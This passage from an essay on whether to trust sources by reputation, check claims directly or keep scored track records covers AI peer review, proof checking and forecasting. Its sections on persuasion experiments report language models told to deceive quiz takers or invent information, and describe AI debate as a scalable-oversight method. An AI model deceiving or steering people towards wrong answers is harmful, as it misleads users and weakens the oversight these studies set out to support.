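A source does better by being honest when this is below zero, which happens when *q* is greater than *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*). If the gain is 1 and the standing at stake is worth 19, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20. Checking just over one claim in twenty is then enough to leave a cheating source worse off on average, and readers can accept the rest without checking them.

| Standing at stake (*L*), with a gain of 1 | Share of claims the community must check |
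|---|---|
| 99 | just over 1% |
| 19 | just over 5% |
| 4 | just over 20% |
| 1 | just over 50% |
| 0 | checking every claim only removes the gain |

Reputation therefore lets a small amount of verification cover many claims, but it cannot replace verification completely. If nobody ever checks, *q* is zero and the author keeps the gain, however much reputation is at stake. The model applies to careless authors as well as dishonest ones, because the gain can be the time saved by not checking the work.

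Easier writing strains this arrangement even if authors are no less honest. Suppose a field's checkers can handle 60 claims a month. When authors submit 1,000, the checkers cover 6%, which is enough to keep authors honest if the standing at stake is worth 19. If submissions rise by half, about as much as Kusumegi and colleagues found among authors who took up AI, coverage falls to 4% and authors would need more than 24 at stake to stay honest. At 3,000 submissions, they would need more than 49. To keep authors honest, the community has to employ more checkers, make checking faster or punish failures more heavily.

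Checks also miss some unsound claims. If they catch only half, the community has to check twice as many claims as it would if checks caught them all. A reader who sees the finished report but not the analyses the author discarded may catch far fewer than half.

The penalty must also be real. Someone about to leave a field has little standing to lose there, and *L* shrinks further if a person who gets caught can start again under a new name. An anonymous author risks almost nothing, and arXiv's endorsers risk little more. Jarczewski points out that communities can adjust the penalty to the fault. Experts who admit the limits of their knowledge lose only a little standing, while those who exaggerate it lose more, because exaggeration also gives people a reason to doubt what they say about their own competence. This rewards authors for stating how sure they are.

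### How a novice can tell whose reputation is deserved

The model assumes that readers know who has a good reputation and who has lost one. A reader who relies on a reputation is trusting the people who formed it, and she can ask whether they are trustworthy, and then whether the people who vouch for them are.

Levy favours deference, but he makes much of the case for this objection. He argues that novices know the usual signs of expertise, and so do people who want to pass for experts. Opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", which copied the format of the official IPCC reports. A small group of right-wing paediatricians founded the American College of Pediatricians, and many people mistook one of its statements for the view of the profession, which the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics represents better. The publisher Elsevier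 worked with drug companies on promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Such cases also hurt honest institutions, because knowing that some journals are fake gives people a reason to trust all journals less.

Levy doubts that a novice can overcome this problem by looking more closely. Track records are often hard to read without specialist knowledge. A practised debater can raise more points than an honest opponent has time to answer. Each side accuses the other of dishonesty or of serving its funders, and the reader often can't tell which accusation is fair without settling the original dispute.

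The chain of trust can still end in something a novice can see for herself. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen borrows an example from Philip Kitcher. People trust mechanical engineers because the things they make work. The engineers trust applied physicists, who in turn trust theoretical physicists. Someone who has only seen the machines work has a reason to trust theoretical physicists. Jarczewski makes a similar point about whole communities. If reputations regularly misled people on practical matters, the failures would add up, and people would stop relying on reputations.

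These replies are convincing for engineering and for much of medicine, where mistakes eventually show. They help the councillor much less. If Lind is wrong about immigration and support for welfare, no obvious failure will reveal the mistake, and other causes could explain whatever happens to public opinion.

Levy would stop expecting novices to solve the problem and instead change the conditions in which they judge, for example by making it harder for people without expertise to look like experts. He thinks readers who choose their sources well owe much of that ability to families and schools that taught them whom to trust. If so, the premise that a person can find out who the experts are is true for some people and not others, through no merit or fault of their own.

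### Communities that trust the wrong people

Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps because they get their news from friends who think alike. Hearing those voices is usually enough to burst the bubble. Members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust everyone outside it, and they must share that distrust to belong.

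An echo chamber can grow stronger when its members meet disagreement. If a leader predicts that outsiders will call the group a cult, the leader's standing rises when they do. Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that a pizza restaurant was the site of a child trafficking ring. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Other believers on the online forum where the theory had spread decided that he was a paid actor.

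Under the checking model, reputation fails in such a group because an insider whom outsiders refute loses no standing inside the group and may even gain some. *L* is then zero or negative, so even constant outside checking will not make honesty the better choice for insiders.

Nguyen asks what a teenager who grew up in an echo chamber could do, having reasonably trusted parents and teachers and now distrusting everyone else. The advice to defer to reputable people would keep the teenager in the echo chamber. Jarczewski accepts this kind of result for a similar character, Alec, who grew up in an isolated sect. Alec's trust in the guru gives him beliefs that are justified but false.

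This is a serious drawback, but thinking independently would not avoid it. Nguyen's teenager already seeks out new sources, investigates them and decides whom to believe, but goes wrong because the beliefs that guide those decisions came from the echo chamber. The only complete escape Nguyen finds is to suspend all beliefs and start again, giving every source the same initial trust. He knows that few people would see a reason to do this. Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father raised him to lead the movement, did something close to it over several years. The change began when Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish fellow student, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned his trust. This is only one case, and Nguyen does not claim to know how to build such trust reliably.

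A smaller lesson from Nguyen applies to ordinary communities. If someone chooses her advisers because they already favour the Paleo diet, she learns almost nothing from their agreement about it, even if each of them reached that view independently.

### When everybody defers

If everyone in a community defers, there is nobody to defer to. Huemer considers a version of this worry, that students who don't learn to think critically will never become the next generation of philosophers. He answers that few students will become philosophers anyway, and that a later benefit to knowledge doesn't make critical thinking the rational way to form beliefs now. That may settle how one student should form beliefs, but a group still needs someone to check claims.

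Levy says most climate scientists would not spend weeks answering Fleming, because they expect a specialist in the right area to do it if the argument deserves an answer. How safe this is depends on how likely each specialist is to respond. Suppose 100 people could answer a new claim and each decides independently. If each has a 3% chance of answering, there is about a 5% chance that nobody does. If each has a 1% chance, that rises to about 37%.

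The rewards tend to discourage checking. Levy notes that journals prefer new positive findings, so researchers who repeat an experiment and fail to get its result may struggle to publish. Also, if the threat of checks keeps authors honest, checkers will find few errors, and funders may decide that the checks are a waste of money. Once the checks stop, authors can again benefit from making unsound claims.

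A community can reduce these problems by paying people to verify claims and choosing at random which claims to check. Medicine partly does the first through the organisations that Alexander credits with sifting studies. Levy also wants people to use their own judgment in their own fields, where they can contribute something. The case for trusting the source is therefore strongest as advice to people outside a field. Specialists who followed it in their own field would remove the checks that make it good advice for everyone else.

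### Reputations outside their field

A person's reputation often extends beyond the skills that earned it. Levy calls expertise "brittle". He reports that even skilled surgeons' ability at a procedure does not predict how well they do on a simulation of it, but practice on the simulator does.

Naomi Wolf's 2019 book *Outrages* argued that the persecution of gay men in Britain increased dramatically in the second half of the nineteenth century. Wolf took the phrase "death recorded" in court records as evidence of executions. In a live radio interview, the cultural historian Matthew Sweet pointed out that it meant a death sentence that nobody carried out. Wolf had not been obviously careless, since several people with excellent reputations had missed the error too. Experts had supervised and examined the Oxford doctoral thesis on which she based the book, and a prominent human rights lawyer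 had read the phrase the same way.

A person can also use a sound reputation to mislead. David Irving, who denies the Holocaust, wrote a 1964 book on German V-weapons that people still regard highly. Levy thinks Irving's real expertise helps him fool readers who try to judge the historical arguments for themselves.

Supporters of deference can answer that reputation should be specific to a subject. Jarczewski describes reputation as a profile of what someone knows in a given field, and he expects communities to punish experts who stray beyond theirs. But somebody has to notice when they do, and the boundary of a field can be very narrow. Wolf's advisers knew nineteenth-century literature or modern law, but interpreting the phrase required knowledge of the nineteenth-century courts. To see the gap in advance, a reader would need to know what each adviser had got right and on which topics.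 A scored record could hold that information, but general esteem rarely conveys it.

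## The case for checking the claim itself

Someone who can check a claim doesn't need to know whether its author deserves their reputation. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this idea precise in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 essay on the website Read the Sequences. He imagines Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each making a surprising statement about rocks. A listener who has only their word should believe Barry and doubt Charles. But if both then present full, equally good technical cases with references that check out, and the listener can follow the arguments, Barry has at most a small advantage.

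As a conditional probability, the claim is

P(true | argument, author) = P(true | argument).

Yudkowsky argues that once a reader has evaluated an argument, knowing who made it does not change the probability that the statement is true. His reasoning is that if a statement is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they have seen those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore evidence of how good the arguments are, and a reader who has evaluated them no longer needs that evidence.

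Suppose that a claim has an even chance of being true, and that 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones have a strong argument behind them. An expert endorses 90% of the claims with strong arguments and 10% of the others. A reader who knows only that the expert endorses the claim should be 74% confident. A reader who has examined the argument and found it strong should be 80% confident, whether the expert endorses the claim or rejects it.

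### What happens when a reader can check only part

The result depends on the expert having no evidence beyond the argument that the reader sees. Yudkowsky admits that this is never quite true. Good authorities are more likely to know of opposing evidence, and judging a step in the argument may take intuitions from thirty years of experience. A reader who can't follow the argument must also rely on the speaker. Yudkowsky would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But he once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

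Most readers can evaluate only some of the steps in an argument. Suppose every argument has ten steps, and an unsound one has a single flaw, equally likely to be in any step. Suppose also that an established author's arguments are sound 90% of the time and an unknown author's 30% of the time. The table gives the chance that an argument is sound after a reader has checked some of the steps and found nothing wrong.

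| Steps checked | Established author | Unknown author |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30% |
| 6 | 96% | 52% |
| 9 | 99% | 81% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The author's name stops mattering only in the last row. After the reader has checked six steps, it still makes a difference of 44 percentage points. The table also overestimates how well the reader can detect flaws, because it assumes that flaws fall at random. An author who knows which four steps the reader can't follow can put the flaw there, and checking the other six won't reveal it.

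Checking each step of an argument won't catch every flaw. Lind's report on immigration may contain no mistakes and still mislead the councillor, because she can't see the models that the AI agent tried and left out.

### An old ideal and a new premise

Scientists have long held that they should judge claims without regard to who makes them. The sociologist Robert Merton called this norm universalism in 1942, and journals that hide authors' names from reviewers are trying to follow it. The practical objection has always been that checking takes too much time. Levy estimated that answering one climate contrarian would take him hundreds of hours, and nobody can spend that long on every claim.

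AI may remove much of the effort of checking claims. The technology that made arguments easy to write can also look up references, rerun analyses and test the steps of a proof. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, writes that most of the work of finding things out together is checking claims and tracing where they come from, and that AI helps mainly by making far more of this clerical work possible. How much AI helps depends on the subject.

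### Proofs that a computer can check

The case for checking the claim itself is strongest in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write proofs that a computer can check. Whoever the author is, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results already proved.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal version of its AI model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions but keep ordinary notions of length and angle. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved rule for moving points) on such a space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. Antipov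 (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research") that the paper is five pages long.

The website Go Check Yourself then rebuilt the proof from its source files, as it describes in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). It ran three proof checkers, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and all accepted the proof. To test one checker, the site withheld an axiom that the proof needs, and the checker correctly rejected the proof.

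The audit also had to confirm that the theorem in the code matches the famous problem. A kernel can't do this, because it checks whatever statement it receives. The mathematicians Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such operators in the 1980s on Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces, so an error in one definition could have produced a correct proof of an old result. Go Check Yourself unfolded the definitions and found that the statement does concern Hilbert spaces.

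In 2023 Enflo also posted a preprint that claimed the opposite answer for Hilbert spaces. Few people had more standing on this question, and a reader who went by reputation would have sided with him. The two claims can't both be true, but a machine has checked one of them, so nobody has to weigh Enflo's record against Claude's.

A proof-checking kernel can handle a proof of almost any length. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which follows the argument Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor made in the 1990s, has about 13 million lines, and Anthropic checked it with two independent programs. In November 2026 Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers, which he had worked out with Claude and released as millions of lines of Lean. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*,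 put that proof at more than 250,000 pages, which no one will read in full.

A proof in ordinary prose can take far more work to check, even when it is short. In August 2026 Alpöge released a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, on a long-standing question about the six-dimensional sphere. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford University, complained to Quanta Magazine that it was badly written. Some claims are easy to check without Lean. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that Alpöge and a Claude model refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, with a single example announced in a tweet. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant can be reversed. To confirm the example, a reader only needs to compute the determinant and check that two different inputs give the same output.

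### What a check costs elsewhere

Few other claims come in a form that a kernel can read.

| Kind of claim | What a check involves | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Running a proof checker and reading the statement | Whether the result is new or important |
| Computer code | Running tests | What the code does with inputs that nobody tested |
| Citation | Finding the source and reading it | Whether other sources disagree |
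| Empirical finding | Rerunning the analysis, trying others, collecting new data | Data and analyses that the authors kept to themselves |
| Forecast | Waiting | Everything, until the date arrives |
| Policy recommendation | Checking the factual premises | How to weigh those who gain against those who lose |

Tests for code are easy to run, but they can pass a wrong program. The developers of CodeContests+, a collection of programming problems, had a language model write extra tests partly because the original ones accepted some incorrect solutions, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Tests also can't settle whether a project should want a change, so a maintainer still has to decide that.

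More thorough checks of an empirical finding take more time and money. A program can rerun Lind's code in minutes. Trying every reasonable alternative model takes longer, though AI agents can now do much of that too. Running a new international survey takes years and a lot of money, and language models don't make this much cheaper. Even if the facts behind a policy recommendation were checked perfectly, the councillor would still have to decide how much she cares about wages, fairness and newcomers. Some arguments about values are better than others, but nobody can check them later against a known answer.

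### How much AI reviewers catch

Scientific papers lie in the middle of this range, and researchers have begun to measure how well AI reviewers find errors in them. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. The best system cost about 30 cents per paper, while one of the commercial tools cost about $50 and caught 57.

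In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without it, they might have tried many analyses and published the one that worked. The systems' failure to notice deletions is the weakness that matters most to the councillor, because AI agents can now produce a hundred analyses for the price of a coffee.

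Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system left 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and about seven of those 51 matched a planted error. Nobody knows how many of the rest were right, because the original papers had flaws of their own. Litvak also used a language model to decide which comments matched which errors and only spot-checked its decisions.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran twelve reviewing systems on the altered papers and on clean copies. The best system for astrophysics caught 71% of the errors, and the best for machine learning, a different system, caught 81%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and mathematical objections were the largest source of false positives. The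 false-positive count covers only clear-cut objections, and the judges were mostly language models, which the researchers compared with a human on one paper.

The choice of model mattered most. Given the same instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points. Two smaller models trained specifically to review papers caught almost nothing. An editor told that "an AI" reviewed a paper therefore learns very little without knowing which one, so the checker needs a track record too.

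On the astrophysics papers, Claude caught 79% of numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could write and run its own checks. Misused citations were the hardest errors to catch in these papers. A system that had to fetch and read the cited papers caught 47% of the misused citations, and no other system caught more than 27%. Spotting an invented reference, the kind of evidence behind arXiv's ban, is much easier than finding that a real reference doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

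*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, authors and organisers rated AI reviews above human ones for technical accuracy. They also complained that the AI reviews misread some equations and tables, ran too long, and had trouble separating serious problems from minor ones.

Fact-checking shows a similar gain in scale. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, far more than they could pay people to check, on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough to compare the accuracy of different chatbots, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a particular claim is true.

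These checkers could change the incentives for honesty described in the case for deference. A community that can check only 6% of its papers needs authors with a lot of standing to lose. If a machine reviews every paper and catches 70% of unsound claims, even an author with little standing does better by being honest. But authors can run the same machine before they submit. Honest authors will fix the errors it finds, which is an improvement, but dishonest ones can keep revising until it finds nothing, leaving only errors it can't detect. Using several different reviewers and keeping the choice secret would make this harder.

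### Whether listeners can tell good arguments from bad

Most people will never run these tools and will only hear the arguments. The case for checking therefore depends on people finding true arguments more convincing than false ones, at least when both sides have equal help. *Who is arguing for?*, published in the magazine The Argument, offers a hopeful version of this case. It responds to the journalist Joe Weisenthal, who had become cynical about debate because a language model can argue for nearly anything. It argues that public arguments are for the silent audience, and that if everyone's prose sounds cogent, the audience will have to judge the arguments rather than the prose, and the worst arguments will improve. A reader objected that current models are better at smooth prose than at rigour, so flaws become harder to spot.

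Experiments mostly support readers who judge a claim by its content. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. It also made the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% under others. Across all models and instructions, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect of producing many claims quickly.

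The number of claims also explains much of AI's advantage over people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and AI moved listeners 4.6 percentage points further. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message lengths, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its advantage over debaters they had coached disappeared. Listeners could hardly tell which claims were accurate. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had made things up. Among listeners the researchers reached again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

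If both sides have the same model, neither can win by making more claims. But if listeners respond to the number of claims and can't tell true ones from false ones, neither side has a reason to be accurate.

It is hard to say who is right in a political argument, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions with correct answers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers earned money for accuracy while a partner tried to steer them towards either the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for succeeding.

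| Quiz takers' partner | Accuracy when steered right | Accuracy when steered wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Quiz takers working alone got 30% of answers wrong. A truthful Claude corrected about two fifths of those errors, while a deceptive Claude spoiled only about a fifth of the answers that would have been right. Truth had the larger effect proportionally, but there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Someone who met truthful and deceptive versions equally often would average about 69% correct, slightly below the 70% for working alone.

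*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found even less of an advantage for truth, and only when people were already confident in their own answer. People learned to distrust an assistant that was always wrong if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

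*Just the Facts* (2026) examined why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect dropped sharply only when the researchers told the AI not to use evidence and reasoned argument. People do respond to evidence, so it can help true claims persuade them. Invented evidence can persuade them too, unless somebody checks it.

### Debate between AIs

In these experiments, each listener heard only one side. AI safety researchers have studied a fairer contest, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. They hope each debater will expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge can supervise systems that know more than the judge does.

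Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with people judging claims about little-known technologies. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but judges were still wrong 42.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Among AI judges, one improved from 85% to 90%, and another seems to have got worse.

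Elasky and colleagues found a condition that may explain some of the mixed results. In their version, one model answers a programming or logic problem, a second criticises the answer, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. Criticism helped in three of the five combinations of models they tried, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as something to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarise it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Most of the benefit came from one good critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

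A judge gains more from an opponent who points to something she can check, such as an input on which a program fails, than from an eloquent one. On an open political question, there may be nothing like that to check. A less adversarial format may also help. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models worked together to find the exact point on which they disagreed, and judges reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate.

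The quality of an argument may not even show whether its author believes it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuaded judges more often when they defended positions that matched their earlier answers. But in direct comparisons, arguments that contradicted those answers tended to get higher ratings for quality.

### Why economists expect checking to stay scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, doubt that AI will make checking output as cheap as producing it. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, which does not grow. As output becomes abundant, people who can judge its quality become the scarce resource.

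Litvak's figures show how this can happen even with a good AI reviewer. At 51 comments per paper, an editor who spends one minute on each comment would need about 850 hours for 1,000 papers, and deciding whether a comment is right will often take longer than a minute.

Catalini and colleagues go further and call AI-led verification an illusion. That is too strong for mathematics, where a proof assistant's kernel checks whether a proof is valid and people only need to read the statement. It is more persuasive where one language model judges another's work, since both may have learned the same mistakes. Litvak's results support both sides. Pooling different systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, but all of the systems missed the same seven omissions.

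Two other problems would remain even if the tools improved. Verification is a public good. When one person checks a claim, everyone who relies on it benefits, so each of them would prefer that someone else do the checking. The economists also worry about what they call the missing junior loop. People learn to judge work by first doing its simpler parts, and if AI takes over those parts, fewer people will become experts who can check the rest.

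As long as expert time is short, a community has to decide which claims its experts will look at. It can choose at random, let an AI reviewer flag the doubtful ones, or go by who made the claim. Going by who made the claim takes almost no effort, but it brings reputation back in before anyone has checked anything.

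## The case for scored records in place of general standing

A community that uses reputation to decide whose claims deserve attention can at least measure how accurate people have been. Supporters of scored records would measure accuracy separately for each topic and give it more weight than fame or titles. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), which proposes AI tools to help people work out whom to trust, argues that pundits face no consequences when their bold predictions fail, since they can just make new ones. It adds that a general reputation mixes many qualities and is easier to game.

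A record of outcomes can show that someone predicts elections well and epidemics poorly. Outsiders can read it without accepting a group's view of who is trustworthy, which matters for echo chambers like those Nguyen describes. A forecaster also can't buy a favorable election result the way an author can buy flattering reviews. These advantages depend on someone scoring claims fairly and on past accuracy being some guide to whether the next claim is right.

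### Grading a forecast

Counting right and wrong answers is the simplest way to score a source, but it treats a cautious guess and a confident promise alike. A grader can do better when forecasters attach probabilities to their claims. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For *N* forecasts it is

*B* = (1 ÷ *N*) × the sum of (*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose a forecaster gives three events a 90% chance each, and one of them fails to happen.

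| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Happened | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 90% | Happened | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 90% | Did not happen | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

A forecaster who always says 90% and is right two times out of three gets an average Brier score of 0.277, where lower is better. This forecaster would have done better by admitting ignorance and answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. Anyone who always says 90% has to be right more than 70% of the time to beat 0.25.

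The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but says *f*, her expected score is

*p* × (1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*) × *f*² = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p*, states a forecast *f*, and is penalized by the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, her expected penalty is *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². Her forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when she states what she believes. If she believes 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for exaggerating to 90%. Many rules that look just as sensible lack this property. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, she would expect 0.42 for an honest 70% and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain, so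 the rule would reward her for overstating her confidence.

Good forecasters need two abilities, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls calibration and resolution. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A forecaster with good resolution gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose 70 of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 70% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another says 90% for 60 of the events, of which 54 happen, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 happen. Her score is 0.15. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a reader tell which events are more likely.

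*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) gives rough reference scores of 0.2 to 0.3 for people and 0.1 to 0.2 for prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes. But scores also depend on the difficulty of the questions. A mediocre forecaster of safe seats can easily get a better score than a brilliant forecaster of close races. Comparing two scores is fair only if both forecasters answered the same questions or the grader has corrected for difficulty.

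### How long a record has to be

Lind, the invented sociologist, got 14 of her 20 earlier predictions right. That is 70%, but with so few predictions her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Suppose the councillor wants to know whether Lind is more accurate than an ordinary sociologist, who is right 60% of the time.

She would need about 180 resolved claims. This figure comes from a standard test of a single proportion. The test starts by assuming that the source is right 60% of the time. It has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting that assumption (counting errors in either direction) and an 80% chance of rejecting it when the source is really right 70% of the time. The number of claims required is

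*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 181.

| True accuracy of the source | Claims needed to tell it from 60% |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 16 |
| 80% | about 42 |
| 70% | about 181 |
| 65% | about 740 |

A record can therefore identify an excellent source fairly soon, but takes very long to rank sources of nearly equal quality. The calculation also assumes that every claim turns out clearly true or false, that the claims are equally hard, and that the source's accuracy is constant and its errors independent. Independence is often unrealistic. If Lind's claims come in groups of five that tend to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the councillor needs three times as many claims, or about 540. If she is comparing two sources and knows neither one's accuracy, she needs about 356 claims from each.

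She needs fewer claims if she only wants to pick which of two sources is more likely to be right and can accept some mistakes. After 20 claims each, a source that is right 70% of the time has about a 69% chance of being ahead of a source that is right 60% of the time, and about a 20% chance of being behind it. Otherwise they are tied. After 100 claims each, the better source has only about a 6% chance of being behind.

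Scoring by topic makes a record take longer to build. A commentator who makes 20 checkable claims a year, spread evenly over four topics, needs 36 years to reach 180 claims on any one topic. Supporters most want these topic-specific records, but they are the slowest to build, and a newcomer starts with none.

One way to handle short records is to rank sources by the lower limit of the plausible range instead of the average. Lind's 14 out of 20 has a lower limit of 48%. A colleague with 130 out of 200 has a lower average, 65%, but ranks above her because the lower limit is 58%. The Prediction Archive, a public database in which AI finds and grades tens of thousands of old predictions, uses a formula of this kind called the Wilson score. The economist Alex Tabarrok was surprised to find himself its top-ranked individual, and notes that Bryan Caplan was more accurate but had made fewer predictions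 (Tabarrok 2026, *The Prediction Archive*). He also advises readers not to take the numbers too seriously, because some of the "predictions" the AI picked out seem to be remarks about current events.

### Reliability tracking

Compiling such records by hand would take far too long for most public figures. Forethought proposes that language models do it, in a tool it calls reliability tracking:

1. The tool collects a person's or organisation's past public statements in a database.
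2. It takes a sample of specific claims, dates them and sorts them into types such as factual claims, predictions and promises.
3. A language model scores each claim. It compares factual claims with primary sources and predictions with later events, and it looks at whether the person kept each promise on time.
4. The tool combines the scores into a rating for each type of claim. Readers can inspect the method, and the tool can flag patterns, such as someone who is reliable on one topic but overpromises on another.

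A browser add-on would then show the ratings, with a warning beside unreliable sources.

Forethought estimates that checking one claim might take thousands of tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge, and that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. At 5,000 tokens per claim and one to ten cents per thousand tokens, Forethought's assumed price for a related tool, checking 180 claims would cost between $9 and $90. That is expensive for one reader but cheap for a newspaper whose readers would all use the result. For most people, the lack of claims that can be scored will be a bigger obstacle than the price of scoring them.

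Grading errors make the shortage worse. Forethought expects that developers could keep them small enough for the ratings to be useful. But if the model misgrades one claim in ten at random, a source that is right 70% of the time will appear to be right 66% of the time, and a 60% source will appear to be a 58% source. Telling the two sources apart then takes about 290 claims instead of 180.

The researchers worry more about how people will respond than about the technology. Readers may not care enough to use the ratings. Sources with bad ratings have an incentive to call the tool biased or to build a rival that rates them better, and some may sue. Forethought suggests publishing the full method so that anyone can audit it, and starting with users who have a strong reason to care, such as investors who trade on companies' statements.

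Several tools now do parts of this job. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* covers Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. By late November 2026 it had extracted 14,035 forecasts made since 2008 and graded 5,807 of them. Of those graded, 41% came true. MissedTakes' *How Accurate Are NFL Experts' Predictions?* covers 11,180 graded predictions about American football by 851 pundits, an average of about 13 each.

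Records of AI forecasts are shorter still. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) lists 22 forecasts each for the researchers Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner and 12 for Ajeya Cotra. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 forecasts, of which five had settled and one had come true. These records are fine for looking up what somebody said, but far too short for ranking people.

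The choice of whom to score can also mislead. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately logs the loudest predictions, so its hit rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. In *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see?*, a developer asked online which thinkers' past predictions an automated scorer should cover. One commenter admitted being tempted to name a critic of AI progress just to see him look bad, and recommended choosing people in some random way. Another wanted a searchable database with the exact wording of every statement. The developer agreed that a public ranking should cover a good range of people, but still saw a use for reports on individual thinkers.

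### Whether skill lasts and whether it transfers

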